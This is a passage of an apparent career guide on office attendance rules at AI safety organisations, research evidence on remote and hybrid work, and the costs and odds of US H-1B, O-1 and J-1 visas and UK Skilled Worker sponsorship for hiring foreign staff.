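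FAR.AI has hired researchers from almost anywhere, but in 2025 it wanted its Senior Communications Manager to be in Berkeley or a US-compatible time zone. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI risks, hires remotely but strongly prefers people in the UK, the Bay Area or on the US East Coast.

The table is ordered roughly from the strictest terms to the most flexible. A dash means no relocation terms are listed here; the employer may still offer help.

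| Employer and work | Where staff work | Relocation help | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, business operations | San Francisco or Washington office, full time | Costs covered | May 2026 |
| METR, technical | Berkeley office, 3–5 days a week | Stipend | March 2026 |
| Redwood Research, technical | Berkeley | — | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | San Francisco office, 3 days a week | Yes | September 2026 |
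| AI Security Institute, technical | London office, at least 3 days a week | — | February 2026 |
| Apollo Research, all staff | London or San Francisco, in person by default | Yes | November 2026 |
| ARC, research | Berkeley office preferred, remote in some cases | — | October 2025 |
| Anthropic, alignment research | Any office for at least 25% of the time, Bay Area preferred | Yes | January 2026 |
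| Google DeepMind, safety research | Flexible, San Francisco or London favoured | — | July 2026 |
| FAR.AI, *Senior Communications Manager* | Berkeley, or remote in US-compatible time zones | — | December 2025 |
| Safe AI Forum, events | Remote, with three preferred regions and 4–8 trips a year | — | January 2026 |
| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist* | Remote in most countries, Berkeley or Singapore | — | June 2026 |

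Relocation help makes these offices accessible to people who could move if they had the money. Anthropic also allows some flexibility while a new employee is moving.

### How Coefficient Giving pays people to come in

Coefficient Giving leans towards working in person "where feasible", but mostly encourages attendance with money instead of requiring it (Coefficient Giving, May 2026). It has main offices in San Francisco and Washington, shared workspaces in New York and London, and remote staff in around a dozen countries.

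Staff who regularly work from the San Francisco or Washington office (roughly twice a week) get 10% added to their base pay. In New York the bonus is 5%, for coming in at least once a week. New employees who move to San Francisco or Washington get their own and their family's relevant costs covered, up to two months of temporary housing, and help from the operations team arranging the move.

Coefficient Giving gives three main reasons for wanting people in its offices. Staff learn more about the organisation's work when they sit near people from other teams. They can build relationships more easily with the many grantees who live in the same cities. And useful conversations often start over lunch or between meetings, and these are hard to reproduce online. It allows remote work because this gives it a much larger pool of candidates and gives staff more freedom to arrange their lives.

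Much of Coefficient Giving's staff, including remote employees, gathers in San Francisco for a week each quarter. Everyone also attends an annual retreat, and many teams hold their own. The organisation pays for flights, lodging and meals. If each retreat also lasts a week, a remote employee might travel for five or six weeks a year, about half the 12 weeks that an Anthropic employee would spend in the office by coming in one week a month.

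Ali Blajda, who leads a software team there, works from Brasília and has also done the job from Uganda and Massachusetts. She expects to move to another country next year because her partner is a diplomat. An employer that insisted on one city would have lost her. She finds remote work isolating at times, and most values the quarterly weeks in San Francisco.

Living near an office doesn't always put people near their own team. Rebca van de Ven moved from Boston to San Francisco but works mostly with people in Britain and the eastern United States, so she often takes calls in the morning and goes to the office in the afternoon. Margaret Andersen in New York works in a different city from her manager and closest teammates. Both value the company of colleagues from other teams, which fits one of Coefficient Giving's reasons for having offices. These accounts come from a post inviting job applications,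 so they are unlikely to include the least satisfied staff.

A bonus has an advantage over a fixed requirement because it lets the employer weigh attendance against everything else a candidate offers. On a salary of $150,000, the full bonus is $15,000. If Coefficient Giving thinks regular attendance is worth about $15,000, it can still hire a remote candidate whose work is worth $40,000 more than the next-best candidate's. An employer that accepts only local staff would lose that candidate.

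The bonus is also small enough that many people would turn it down. In a 2025 study, the economists Zoë Cullen, Bobak Pakzad-Hurson and Ricardo Perez-Truglia estimated from American technology workers' choices between real job offers that these workers would accept about 25% less pay for a partly or fully remote job. People who care strongly about working in AI safety may be more willing to work in the office.

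Coefficient Giving does make attendance compulsory for some jobs. In the same month it advertised business operations posts that require people to work full time in San Francisco or Washington. These posts are close to the Denver manager's line of work. The Nairobi engineer may have a better chance, because Coefficient Giving already employs people in Kenya.

### Work that must happen on site

Some tasks, such as receiving deliveries, repairing equipment and welcoming visitors, can't be done from home. Events managers have to be at their events but need not live near an office. FAR.AI's *Senior Programs and Strategy Manager*, a 2025 job running conferences and workshops, was open to remote candidates whose hours overlapped substantially with Pacific time, and involved about one trip a month. The Safe AI Forum expects its events staff to travel four to eight times a year.

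Employers can easily require a whole department to work on site because some of its work must be done there. An operations team of five may need one person at the front desk, while the other four handle payroll, contracts, budgets and recruitment on a computer. METR (2026) still displayed an expression of interest form, written in 2023, that limited operations jobs to people who could relocate and work in person but described remote work as "not a complete dealbreaker" for technical jobs. This difference matters because experienced operations managers are among the hardest people for the field to hire.

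METR's newer advertisements suggest that it still treats much of its technical work as better in person but possible elsewhere. In one, METR strongly prefers that foreign candidates work in Berkeley. For a cyberforensics job, it described attendance as ideal but offered to be flexible. If an employer makes an exception for a rare specialist, the work probably doesn't have to happen on site, and candidates for other jobs there have some reason to ask for the same exception.

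#### Security

Sensitive work gives employers a stronger reason to require staff to work in the office. An AI company may not want anyone to open an unreleased model's files on a home network, and governments usually restrict their most secret documents to secure rooms. An office lets an employer control who enters, keep some computers off the internet and notice a stranger at a desk. Working from another country adds risks, such as that border officials could search a laptop or a foreign court could demand its contents.

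These risks apply to particular material, and few people handle it all day. AISI gives some of its researchers access to several AI companies' models before release, yet its staff can work partly from home. In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, advertised a job that required eligibility for Developed Vetting, one of the UK's highest security clearances. The institute's general minimum was only four office days a month, although some jobs require more. Employers still have to decide where staff with clearance may read secret material.

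Anthropic sent its San Francisco staff home for two days in August 2026 because of a security problem at its offices. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Tells Staff to Work From Home*, reports that the company's security contractor had warned of a possible strike by guards, although the guards' union said it knew nothing about one. Anthropic evidently expected many staff to be able to work elsewhere briefly, but two days are too few to show whether they could do so permanently.

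Security does not seem to be the main reason for most attendance rules. Coefficient Giving and Apollo Research both say they prefer offices because people work together better there. A candidate can address this by offering to visit often, which would be little use if the job involved secret documents every day.

### Do people learn more when they sit together?

The best evidence for working in an office concerns mentoring. In a 2023 working paper, Natalia Emanuel, Emma Harrington and Amanda Pallais studied software engineers at a large American company whose main campus had two buildings several blocks apart. Some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between the two. The engineers commented on each other's code online, so the economists had a record of how much feedback each person received.

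Before the pandemic, engineers in the same building as all their teammates received 22% more feedback than engineers with distant teammates. Most of the difference disappeared when the offices closed and everybody worked from home. This makes it unlikely that the teams in one building were simply more helpful, since more helpful teams would have kept giving more feedback from home.

The extra feedback meant that engineers who sat together wrote less code, and the drop was greatest among senior engineers, who did much of the teaching. Sitting together reduced pay rises at first but increased them later, which suggests that the training eventually benefited those who received it.

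This trade-off is especially awkward for AI safety employers. MATS found that they are short of senior researchers who can supervise others, and an office could help junior staff by taking up more of those researchers' time. It may still be worth it if the junior staff become supervisors within a few years. An employer that mainly wants more work from an experienced researcher this year has less reason to insist that the researcher move.

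One remote colleague can also affect people who work in the office. In the same study, having a single teammate in the other building reduced the feedback that engineers in the main group gave each other. Teams may have moved their meetings online so that nobody was left out. Hiring the Nairobi engineer could therefore also reduce feedback among her colleagues in Berkeley, and an employer that looked only at her own output would miss this. The further reduction will probably be much smaller if two people on the team already work remotely.

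Offices also seem to help people keep in touch with other teams, as Coefficient Giving believes. Longqi Yang and colleagues used emails, calendars, messages and calls to study more than 61,000 American employees of Microsoft in the first half of 2020. They estimated that company-wide remote work cut the share of collaboration time people spent with other parts of the company by about a quarter. The move was sudden and came during a pandemic, so a company that planned for remote work and brought people together every few months might see a smaller drop.

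### Distant research teams and new ideas

In a 2023 article in Nature, Yiling Lin, Carl Benedikt Frey and Lingfei Wu analysed 20 million research papers and 4 million patents from the past half-century, comparing teams whose members worked in the same city with teams spread over greater distances. They counted a paper as disruptive if later authors tended to cite it without citing the earlier work it built on, which suggests it opened a new direction.

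About 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive by this measure, compared with about 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. One explanation, based on records of who did what on each paper, is that members of distant teams were more likely to work together on technical tasks, such as analysing data, and less likely to conceive the research together.

If distance causes this difference, it matters for AI safety, where employers value people who choose good research questions. A team could reduce the problem by meeting for a week or two to plan a project and then running the experiments from different cities. But the study did not assign teams at random. Researchers may seek distant partners for projects that need a rare technique or a large dataset, and such projects may be less likely to open a new direction even when the whole team works in one place. Citations are also an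 indirect measure of originality, and many of the papers date from before cheap video calls.

### What happened when people worked from home

The strongest evidence on hybrid work comes from a randomised trial that Nicholas Bloom, Ruobing Han and James Liang published in Nature in 2024. It covered 1,612 graduate employees, including software engineers and marketing and finance staff, in Shanghai at Trip.com, a travel company that Liang co-founded. For six months, those born on odd-numbered days could work from home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while the rest came in all week.

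Hybrid work reduced resignations by a third, from 7.2% of staff to 4.8%. The effect was especially clear among women, non-managers and people with long commutes. The economists found no significant difference in promotions, in how much code engineers wrote or in performance reviews over the next two years. Managers had expected hybrid work to lower productivity by 2.6% on average, but after the trial they thought it had raised productivity by 1%.

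The trial is good evidence against requiring five office days a week for similar jobs. A nonprofit with ten staff has a lot to lose from one resignation, and the trial suggests that two home days would make resignations less likely with little or no downside. It doesn't test fully remote work, because everyone in the trial still saw their colleagues three days a week.

Evidence on fully remote work is more mixed. Michael Gibbs, Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth studied more than 10,000 skilled staff at an Indian technology company who worked from home during the pandemic. The staff worked longer hours but produced slightly less, so their output per hour fell by 8% to 19%. They spent more time in meetings and had fewer long uninterrupted stretches. They had not chosen to work from home, and many had children there.

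Prithwiraj Choudhury, Cirrus Foroughi and Barbara Larson found a better result among examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who could already work from home for most of the week but had to live near headquarters. When the agency let them live anywhere in the country, their output rose by 4.4%. Of these studies, this one is the closest to the Denver manager's case, because it compares two groups who both worked mostly from home but differed in where they could live. However, examiners work largely on their own, while a small research team depends more on frequent discussion.

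Together, these results favour remote work for experienced people with well-defined tasks and an office, at least for the first months, for people still learning the job. The Nairobi engineer could build testing tools from home with fewer problems than a recent graduate would have choosing a first research project from home. No study here compares three days a week in the office with one week a month, the choice that matters most to someone in Denver.

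### Why hybrid work can still shut people out

A hybrid policy helps people who already live near the office. If an employer reduces attendance from five days to three, a researcher in Oakland saves two commutes a week. The Denver manager gains almost nothing, because he would still have to move or fly to California every week.

How an employer groups office days matters more to him than how many there are. Two days a week for 48 weeks comes to 96 office days and 48 return flights a year, while one week a month comes to 60 days and 12 flights. He might persuade his family to accept the monthly schedule if his colleagues came in during the same week. An employer that wants 96 days could let him group them into 12 visits of eight working days, although being away that long each month would be hard on his wife and children.

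Employers will rarely notice this problem by surveying their own staff, because people who couldn't accept the location work somewhere else. Employees may be very happy with three days a week, and resignations may fall, while the hiring pool stays as small as before. To see how much the policy weakens recruitment, an employer could advertise the same job with and without an office requirement and compare the strongest applicants.

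Yuye Ding and colleagues used LinkedIn records to study large American technology and finance companies that ordered staff back to the office. In a 2024 working paper, they reported that more people left after the orders, especially women and senior or highly skilled staff, and that the companies took about 23% longer to fill vacancies. The orders may not explain the whole increase in hiring time, because companies that issue them may differ from others in ways that also affect hiring.

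An Anthropic staff member acknowledged in an online discussion that the company had lost some talented people because of its attendance rule, but thought the benefits to its culture had been worth it so far. The same person had noticed that most of the difficulty with remote colleagues came from time zone differences, and suggested that requiring a similar time zone might be better than requiring regular visits.

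That change would help the manager far more than the engineer. Denver is one hour ahead of Berkeley, so two people who both work nine to five share seven hours. Nairobi is ten or eleven hours ahead, so the engineer would have to work late to speak to her team, because nine in the morning in Berkeley is seven or eight in the evening there. She would share five or six working hours with a London employer, so a British organisation could hire her remotely with much less disruption.

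## What does it take to hire a foreigner in the United States?

To bring an engineer from Nairobi to an office in Berkeley, an employer needs a visa for which both of them qualify. An employer exempt from the annual H-1B cap can apply for an H-1B at any time of year. Other employers have to enter a yearly lottery, unless the candidate has a strong enough public record for an O-1 visa.

The table compares the main routes. The costs and times are approximate, and the costs exclude two six-figure H-1B charges that the government wants to collect.

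| Route | Who qualifies | Cost to the employer | Time before work can start | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work after a US degree | Recent graduates on student visas | Little beyond paperwork | Up to about three months | Permission runs out before the employer can get a longer visa |
| H-1B under the yearly limit | Graduates whose job needs their kind of degree | $2,000–5,000 in fees, plus a lawyer | At least six months, from March to October | Losing the lottery |
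| H-1B from a cap-exempt employer | The same | The same or slightly less | Weeks to months, at any time of year | Officials decide that the employer is not exempt |
| O-1 | People who can document extraordinary ability | Similar fees and a larger legal bill | A few months, mostly to gather evidence | Too little evidence |
| J-1 | Researchers and trainees on approved exchanges | Programme fees of up to a few thousand dollars | A few months | Some people must then go home for two years |
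| Green card | Workers in several categories, some without an employer | Often $10,000 or more, with legal fees | One year to more than ten | Long queues, especially for people born in India or China |

### Work after a US degree

Foreign graduates of American universities are the easiest foreigners for a small nonprofit to hire. Optional Practical Training (OPT) lets them work in their field for a year after the degree on their student visas. Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can usually add two more years if the employer signs a training plan and uses E-Verify, the government's online check of work permission. The graduate files and pays for the application. The employer can see the person's work for up to three years and has several chances to enter them in the H-1B lottery.

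The engineer has never studied in the United States, so this route would take her at least a year, and she would have to pay for a master's degree.

The route may also become more restricted. *U.S. Considers New Six-Figure Fees Following Appellate Court Decision* (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026) reports that the government is considering a $100,000 fee for OPT. In 2025 the government proposed limiting student stays to four years, less time than most doctorates take, unless the student gets an extension. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a survey of international students who planned to finish a doctorate and stay in the country. Under such a rule, 18% said they would definitely not have chosen to study there, and another 31% said they probably would not have. People often say they would leave and then don't, but even a much smaller drop would reduce the number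 of foreign researchers an employer can hire without a lottery.

### How the H-1B lottery works

The government can award 85,000 new H-1B visas a year to employers who are subject to the limit. Of these, 20,000 are for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. Employers register their candidates in March, and those the government selects can start work in October. Kraus notes that employers file hundreds of thousands of registrations a year. Until 2026, every registration in a draw had the same chance of being selected.

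The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) now weights the lottery by pay. The government sets four wage levels for each occupation in each area, from Level I, typical of beginners, to Level IV, typical of the most experienced. Under a rule that took effect on 27 February 2026, a candidate at Level IV is entered in the draw four times, one at Level III three times, one at Level II twice and one at Level I once. Dickinson Wright's *2026 H-1B Employer Punch List* (2026) gives the government's forecast that selections will fall by 48% at Level I and rise by 55% at Level III. Given the weighting, that forecast implies almost no change at Level II and about twice as many selections at Level IV. If the old lottery would have picked 30% of registrations, the new one would pick about 16% at Level I, 31% at Level II, 47% at Level III and 62% at Level IV.

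Kraus objects that this mostly favours seniority. The levels are based on pay relative to others in the same occupation, so a mid-career event planner who earns more than most event planners can have better odds than a young AI engineer with a far higher salary. Kraus cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the rule would raise the median salary of H-1B recipients by only 3%.

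The levels also depend on local pay, which puts employers in expensive cities at a disadvantage. A software developer's salary of $150,000 may count only as Level I or II in the Bay Area but could reach Level III or IV in a cheaper city. An employer could improve a candidate's odds by placing them outside the hub, but the candidate would then miss the contacts and feedback that make the hub useful.

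The actual odds may be better than forecast. President Trump said in September 2026 that registrations by large IT outsourcing firms had fallen by 92%, according to Rediff's *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee for another year* (2026). Fewer registrations from these firms improve the odds for everyone else.

An H-1B ties the worker to an employer. Someone who loses the job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, switch visas or leave. In 2026 the government was planning to abolish this grace period. The deadline is a particular problem at nonprofits that depend on short grants. If a grant ends, an American researcher can spend several months looking for work, but a foreign colleague might have to leave the country.

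### Which nonprofits are cap-exempt?

A nonprofit is cap-exempt if it is affiliated with a university or counts as a research organisation. Since January 2025, research has had to be a fundamental activity of a research organisation, but not necessarily its main one. Before that, the organisation had to be primarily engaged in research.

METR and Redwood Research have a plausible claim under this test, because they mainly do research. A nonprofit that mainly runs courses, organises conferences or lobbies Congress has a weaker one. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to use the lottery. An immigration officer uses the evidence in an employer's petition to decide whether it qualifies, so a first-time applicant cannot be certain that it will.

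The cap exemption covers everyone a qualifying organisation employs, not only its researchers. But every H-1B job must require a degree in a particular field. An accountant's job usually does, while a general operations job that would suit graduates in history or physics may not. A cap-exempt nonprofit could therefore find it harder to get an H-1B for a foreign operations manager than for a foreign engineer, even though experienced managers are among the people AI safety most lacks.

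Some employers subject to the limit can use another organisation's exemption. A petition may be exempt if the worker will spend at least half their time on work that supports the research of a university or research nonprofit, even if they are employed elsewhere. A small company with a large joint project at Berkeley might qualify this way.

The exemption depends on the employer, so a worker can lose it by changing jobs. If METR had hired a researcher from abroad as a cap-exempt employer, that researcher would have to go through the lottery before joining Anthropic on an H-1B, unless they had already been counted against the cap. This helps nonprofits keep staff whom companies could pay much more, but it makes the job less attractive to someone who wants the freedom to move.

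### The dispute over six-figure charges

Employers used to pay between $2,000 and $5,000 in government fees for an H-1B. On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (White House, 2025), a proclamation that ordered officials to restrict H-1B petitions for workers outside the country unless the employer paid $100,000. It applied for 12 months from 21 September 2025. Officials could make exceptions for a person, a company or a whole industry, but the government described such exceptions as "extraordinarily rare" in guidance issued in October 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*.

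This charge applied to universities and research nonprofits too. It did not apply to people already in the United States who switched from another visa to an H-1B without leaving. A nonprofit could therefore hire a Kenyan graduate of Stanford for the usual visa fees, but would have owed $100,000 for an equally good engineer in Nairobi.

Courts have disagreed about whether the charge is legal. On 23 December 2025 a federal judge in Washington DC upheld it, reasoning that immigration law lets the president restrict the entry of foreigners when he finds their entry harmful to American interests. The plaintiffs, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities, appealed within a week, according to the law firm Fragomen. On 8 June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in a case brought by twenty states that the charge amounted to an unlawful tax, and struck down the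 guidance that put it into effect.

The government appealed three days later. The charge briefly took effect again while the appeals court considered a request to pause the ruling, as Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains. On 24 July the court refused that request, so officials could not collect the charge during the appeal.

On 24 August 2026 the government announced the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a proposed rule that would add a $103,265 fee to every petition under the yearly limit. The rule relies on the department's power to set fees that recover the cost of the immigration system, rather than on the president's power over entry, so the June ruling does not settle whether the new fee is lawful.

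The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calculated its proposed $103,265 fee by dividing $8.78 billion in costs by 85,000 petitions and rounding to the nearest $5. The costs go far beyond handling H-1B petitions. Immigration courts would receive about $2.96 billion, a third of the total, according to EIG Law's *DHS Proposes $103,265 Fee for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*. The department considered spreading the cost over all immigration applicants, but argued that employers who can pay skilled workers can better afford the fee. The calculation assumes that employers will still fill all 85,000 places, although the department expects the fee to have a significant economic impact on about 76% of the small organisations that file these petitions.

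On 18 September 2026, days before the $100,000 entry charge was due to expire, Trump extended it to 21 September 2027. A separate order called for closer scrutiny of employers accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B workers. The extension did not overturn the court's decision. *Trump extends H-1B visa fee order as $100,000 charge faces court fight* (Pavithran, 2026) described enforcement as uncertain.

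#### Who would pay which charge

As of early December 2026, employers do not appear to owe either amount, because the July decision prevents collection of the entry charge and the $103,265 fee is still a proposal. But either could apply by the time a worker hired now can start. Written arguments in the Massachusetts appeal were due to finish on 16 October, and the Washington case is also on appeal. If the two appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to decide. *Trump wants a $103,265 fee on new H-1B visas* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the department could make the new fee final by the end of the year.

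The two charges fall on different people, as the table shows.

| H-1B hire | $100,000 entry charge, if courts allow it | $103,265 fee, if it becomes final |
|---|---|---|
| Employer under the limit, worker abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Employer under the limit, worker already in the US on a student visa | No | Yes |
| Cap-exempt employer, worker abroad | Yes | No |
| Cap-exempt employer, worker already in the US | No | No |
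| Extension for an existing H-1B worker | No | No |

The department's text applies the proposed fee to all petitions subject to the cap, with no exception for students already in the country, although Stan reports that they would be spared. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that small employers and nonprofits would also owe the fee unless they are cap-exempt.

Under the proposal, an employer liable for both charges would have to pay both. An employer under the limit could therefore owe $203,265 on top of the ordinary fees for a worker abroad. Neither charge applies to the O-1 or the J-1.

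A trip abroad can move a worker to a different row of the table. People changing from a student visa were exempt from the entry charge only if they stayed in the United States until officials approved the change. If the courts revive the charge, an employer could owe $100,000 for a graduate who flies home while the petition is pending.

### Why the O-1 suits people with publications

An employer can apply for an O-1 visa at any time of year, and for an extra fee of about $3,000 the government decides within about three weeks. It can last three years at first, and the employer can extend it. The difficulty is proving extraordinary ability, which in science and business means being among the small percentage at the top of the field.

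Someone with a major international prize can rely on that. Everyone else has to meet at least three of eight criteria:

- national or international awards for excellence
- membership of associations that require outstanding achievement
- articles about the person in major media or professional publications
- judging other people's work
- original contributions of major significance
- scholarly articles
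- a critical role at organisations with a distinguished reputation
- a high salary compared with others in the field

The officer then considers all the evidence together, so meeting three criteria does not guarantee approval.

A researcher can meet several of these criteria through ordinary academic work. Published papers count as scholarly articles, reviewing conference submissions counts as judging, and a highly cited paper can serve as evidence of a major contribution. A lawyer could build a reasonable case from just six papers, one with 400 citations, and a record of reviewing for two machine-learning conferences.

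The engineer's best work is much harder to document. Her testing tools belong to her employer, and nobody outside the company has seen them. She might show that she had a critical role, but this would count only if her employer has a distinguished reputation. She could improve her case by releasing a tool that other researchers use, writing a paper about it and reviewing for a workshop. A fellowship that ends in a publication would help with her case as well as with references. But building this record could take a year or two, and an employer with a vacancy rarely waits that long.

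An operations manager is in an even weaker position. People who set up good payroll and budget systems seldom win awards, publish articles or judge their peers' work. The manager might qualify on salary and on a critical role at a respected organisation, but those are only two criteria.

Personal contacts also help with O-1 petitions, which usually include letters from experts explaining why the candidate's work is important. Letters from people who have never worked with the candidate can be especially persuasive. A researcher in Berkeley can ask senior people at several organisations who already know the work, while the engineer would have to approach strangers.

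### The J-1 and the green card

Many MATS and Constellation fellows use J-1 exchange visas, which let research scholars stay for up to five years and trainees for up to 18 months. The employer needs a government-approved programme to sponsor the visa, either its own or somebody else's. A J-1 can be a good way to employ a researcher for a fixed-term project, but it isn't meant for permanent staff.

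Some J-1 holders have to spend two years in their home country before they can get an H-1B or a green card, unless the US government waives the rule. The rule can apply if a government paid for the exchange, or if the home country has asked for people with the person's skills to return. The engineer should check whether it applies to her before accepting a J-1 fellowship, because three months in Berkeley could rule out an H-1B for the following two years. She could still apply for an O-1 at a US consulate abroad.

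A green card gives permanent residence and lets its holder work for almost any employer. An employer that sponsors one usually has to advertise the job first and show that no qualified American is available, which often takes more than a year. Researchers with outstanding records can skip this step, and those who have extraordinary ability or whose work serves the national interest can apply without a job offer. The wait is still normally too long to fill a vacancy, so most employers use the green card to keep someone who already works for them on another visa.

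Limits by country of birth make the wait for a green card much longer for some people. Kraus estimates that about a third of elite AI researchers come from India or China, whose citizens often wait years because so many of them apply. The government has also offered a faster "Gold Card" for $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee, but few researchers or nonprofits could afford one, and applicants from India and China might still have to queue.

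Many foreign workers used to complete the last stage of a green card application without leaving the United States. In May 2026 the government introduced a policy of sending applicants abroad to finish at a US consulate. An O-1 researcher might have to leave mid-project with no firm return date, and a delay at the consulate could leave a five-person team one member short for months. O-1 holders may be more exposed than H-1B holders, because a statute explicitly protects H-1B workers who also intend to settle, while O-1 holders rely mostly on regulations. The effect on either group will depend on how readily officials make exceptions.

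### What a 12-person nonprofit would pay

Suppose a Berkeley nonprofit with 12 staff decides in January 2027 to hire the Nairobi engineer for $150,000 a year. Assume that fees and lawyers cost $8,000 for an H-1B and $14,000 for an O-1, and that her salary puts her at Level II, which gives her the 31% chance of selection estimated above.

| | H-1B under the limit | H-1B, cap-exempt | O-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
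| Cost without the new charges | $8,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |
| Cost if both charges apply | $211,265 | $108,000 | $14,000 |
| Chance in the lottery | 31% a year | No lottery | No lottery |
| Earliest likely start | October 2027 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2027 |
| Main doubt | Selection | Whether the nonprofit qualifies | Whether her record is strong enough |

Without a cap exemption, the nonprofit would enter her in the March lottery and learn the result within weeks. It would probably lose, and even if it won, she could not start until October. If it tried again the next year, its chance of winning at least once across the two lotteries would be about 52%, but she might not start until October 2028, and few small teams can hold a post open that long.

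The new charges would make this route unrealistic for most employers of this size. Over a three-year visa, $203,265 comes to about $68,000 a year, equal to 45% of her salary. If she were already in the United States on a student visa, the nonprofit would owe only the proposed fee, and its total would be $111,265.

A cap-exempt nonprofit has a much easier choice because it can file for an H-1B immediately and, under the current court ruling, would pay only the ordinary costs. Even if the entry charge were reinstated, it would pay about half as much as an employer subject to the cap.

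The O-1 would then be worth trying first, even with poor odds. An attempt costs $14,000 and success avoids a bill of $108,000, so a cap-exempt nonprofit would save money on average if its chance of success were above 13%. This leaves out the delay and the risk that a refusal could make later applications harder. An employer subject to the limit can apply for an O-1 and enter the lottery in the same year. Registering for the lottery costs little, because most of the H-1B bill comes only after selection.

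These sums help a published researcher far more than they help the engineer. Her O-1 petition would probably fail on her present record, and her chances would depend mostly on whether the nonprofit is exempt from the H-1B cap.

### What safety employers promise

Several well-known employers, including METR, offer sponsorship, but none can promise a visa. Anthropic tells applicants that if it makes them an offer, "we will make every reasonable effort to get you a visa", and it keeps an immigration lawyer to help. Coefficient Giving has offered to consider sponsorship for American jobs but warned that it does not control who is eligible. FAR.AI has sponsored people who want to work from its Berkeley office. US government jobs are usually open only to citizens.

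The value of a sponsorship offer depends on the employer. A cap-exempt nonprofit could bring the engineer to Berkeley within months, while a company subject to the cap might offer only a single entry in the next lottery. Large companies, however, can afford good lawyers, higher pay and a six-figure charge, and may have offices abroad where she can wait. Before resigning, the engineer should ask which visa the employer plans to use, whether it has won cap-exempt approval before, and what happens to the offer if she is not selected or one of the charges takes effect.

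### The case for the limits and the reply

The Trump administration argues that the H-1B was meant to add skills the country lacked, but that employers have used it to replace Americans with cheaper foreign workers. It says a high price makes employers reserve the visa for people they really need. When Trump extended the entry charge, he said it would "improve labour market access for American workers and graduates", and pointed to the 92% fall in registrations by outsourcing firms. That fall is good evidence that the charge deters those firms, but it doesn't show that they hired Americans instead.

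Critics reply that employers may move the work abroad. *The Trump administration proposes $103,000 fee for H1-B visas* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Wharton economist who expects this. Pavithran reports that Google's parent, Alphabet, has moved to expand in India as the rules change. Bier (2026), in *DHS Is Adding Another $100K Tax on H-1B Visas*, calls the proposed fee a tax and wants Congress to intervene.

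Kraus makes a narrower case for AI researchers. About 72% of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States. In a 2021 survey, 69% of AI researchers working in the country said that visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to good research there. Kraus accepts that foreign researchers compete with some Americans for jobs and that a few might pass secrets to China, but argues that skilled immigrants also create jobs and that companies can reduce the risk of leaks with better vetting and security.

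In AI safety, the government's argument is stronger for junior jobs than for senior ones. Employers already turn away most junior applicants, so an American could often fill a post that would otherwise go to a foreigner. Experienced researchers who can supervise others are scarce everywhere, so keeping a foreign one out is more likely to leave the post empty. The weighted lottery does favour experienced people, but only if the employer can pay them well by local standards.

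A flat fee is a poor way to identify the workers an employer most needs, because an employer's willingness to pay it also depends on how much money the employer has. The proposed fee equals about a fifth of first-year pay for a company researcher on $500,000, but more than two-thirds for the engineer on $150,000. If the fee takes effect, AI companies could keep hiring from abroad while nonprofits without a cap exemption mostly stop, even when a nonprofit has found the better candidate.

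## How open are Britain, the European Union and government institutes to foreign staff?

A London nonprofit can bring the Nairobi engineer to Britain for about £10,000 in fees, with no lottery. Private employers in Britain can hire almost any foreigner if the job is skilled enough and pays enough. Government institutes are harder to join because they have nationality and security rules that a work visa does not satisfy.

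### The Skilled Worker visa

The usual route into a British job is the Skilled Worker visa, which ties the worker to an employer that the Home Office has approved. According to the government guide *Skilled Worker visa*, the job must be in an eligible occupation and pay at least £41,700 a year or the "going rate" for that occupation, whichever is higher. The going rate for researchers with no specified discipline is about £43,600, so a £42,000 salary at a think tank would usually be too low for a foreign researcher to qualify.

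The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the government, explains in *Review of salary requirements* that the going rate stops employers from underpaying foreigners for a particular kind of work, while the general minimum limits migration by people who would contribute less to public finances. In 2024 the government raised the going rates from the 25th percentile of pay in each occupation to the median. It plans to return to the 25th percentile in spring 2027, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Budget unveils reforms to create Europe’s ‘most pro-business migration system’*. The lower rates should help nonprofits that pay less than AI companies for similar work, although they will still have to meet the general minimum, which the government will update in line with wages.

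Some academic jobs start below these levels. In summer 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed a research post on safe AI systems at the University of York, paying £37,694 to £56,535. A foreign applicant might still get a visa on the starting salary, because some recent graduates and people with scientific doctorates can qualify on as little as £33,400.

An employer that has never hired from abroad must first get a sponsor licence. This costs £611 for small businesses and charities, or £1,682 for larger organisations, and usually takes around eight weeks. The employer then issues a certificate of sponsorship for the job, and the worker has three months to apply for the visa. A nonprofit that applies for a licence before it advertises can save a candidate about two months of waiting.

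#### What a five-year hire costs

The table gives the cost of bringing one person from abroad on a five-year visa, at the rates in force since April 2026. The visa and certificate fees come from NHS Employers' *Increases to visa fees announced* (2026).

| Cost | Charity hiring a researcher | Charity hiring an engineer | Larger employer hiring an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor licence | £611 | £611 | £1,682 |
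| Certificate of sponsorship | £525 | £525 | £525 |
| Immigration skills charge | £0 | £2,400 | £6,600 |
| Visa fee | £1,618 | £1,618 | £1,618 |
| Health surcharge, 5 years | £5,175 | £5,175 | £5,175 |
| Total | £7,929 | £10,329 | £15,600 |

The health surcharge gives the worker access to the National Health Service and costs most adults £1,035 a year. The skills charge is a levy on employers who hire from abroad. Several research occupations are exempt from it, according to the government guide *UK visa sponsorship for employers*, but software development is not. A charity would therefore pay £2,400 more for the Nairobi engineer than for a researcher.

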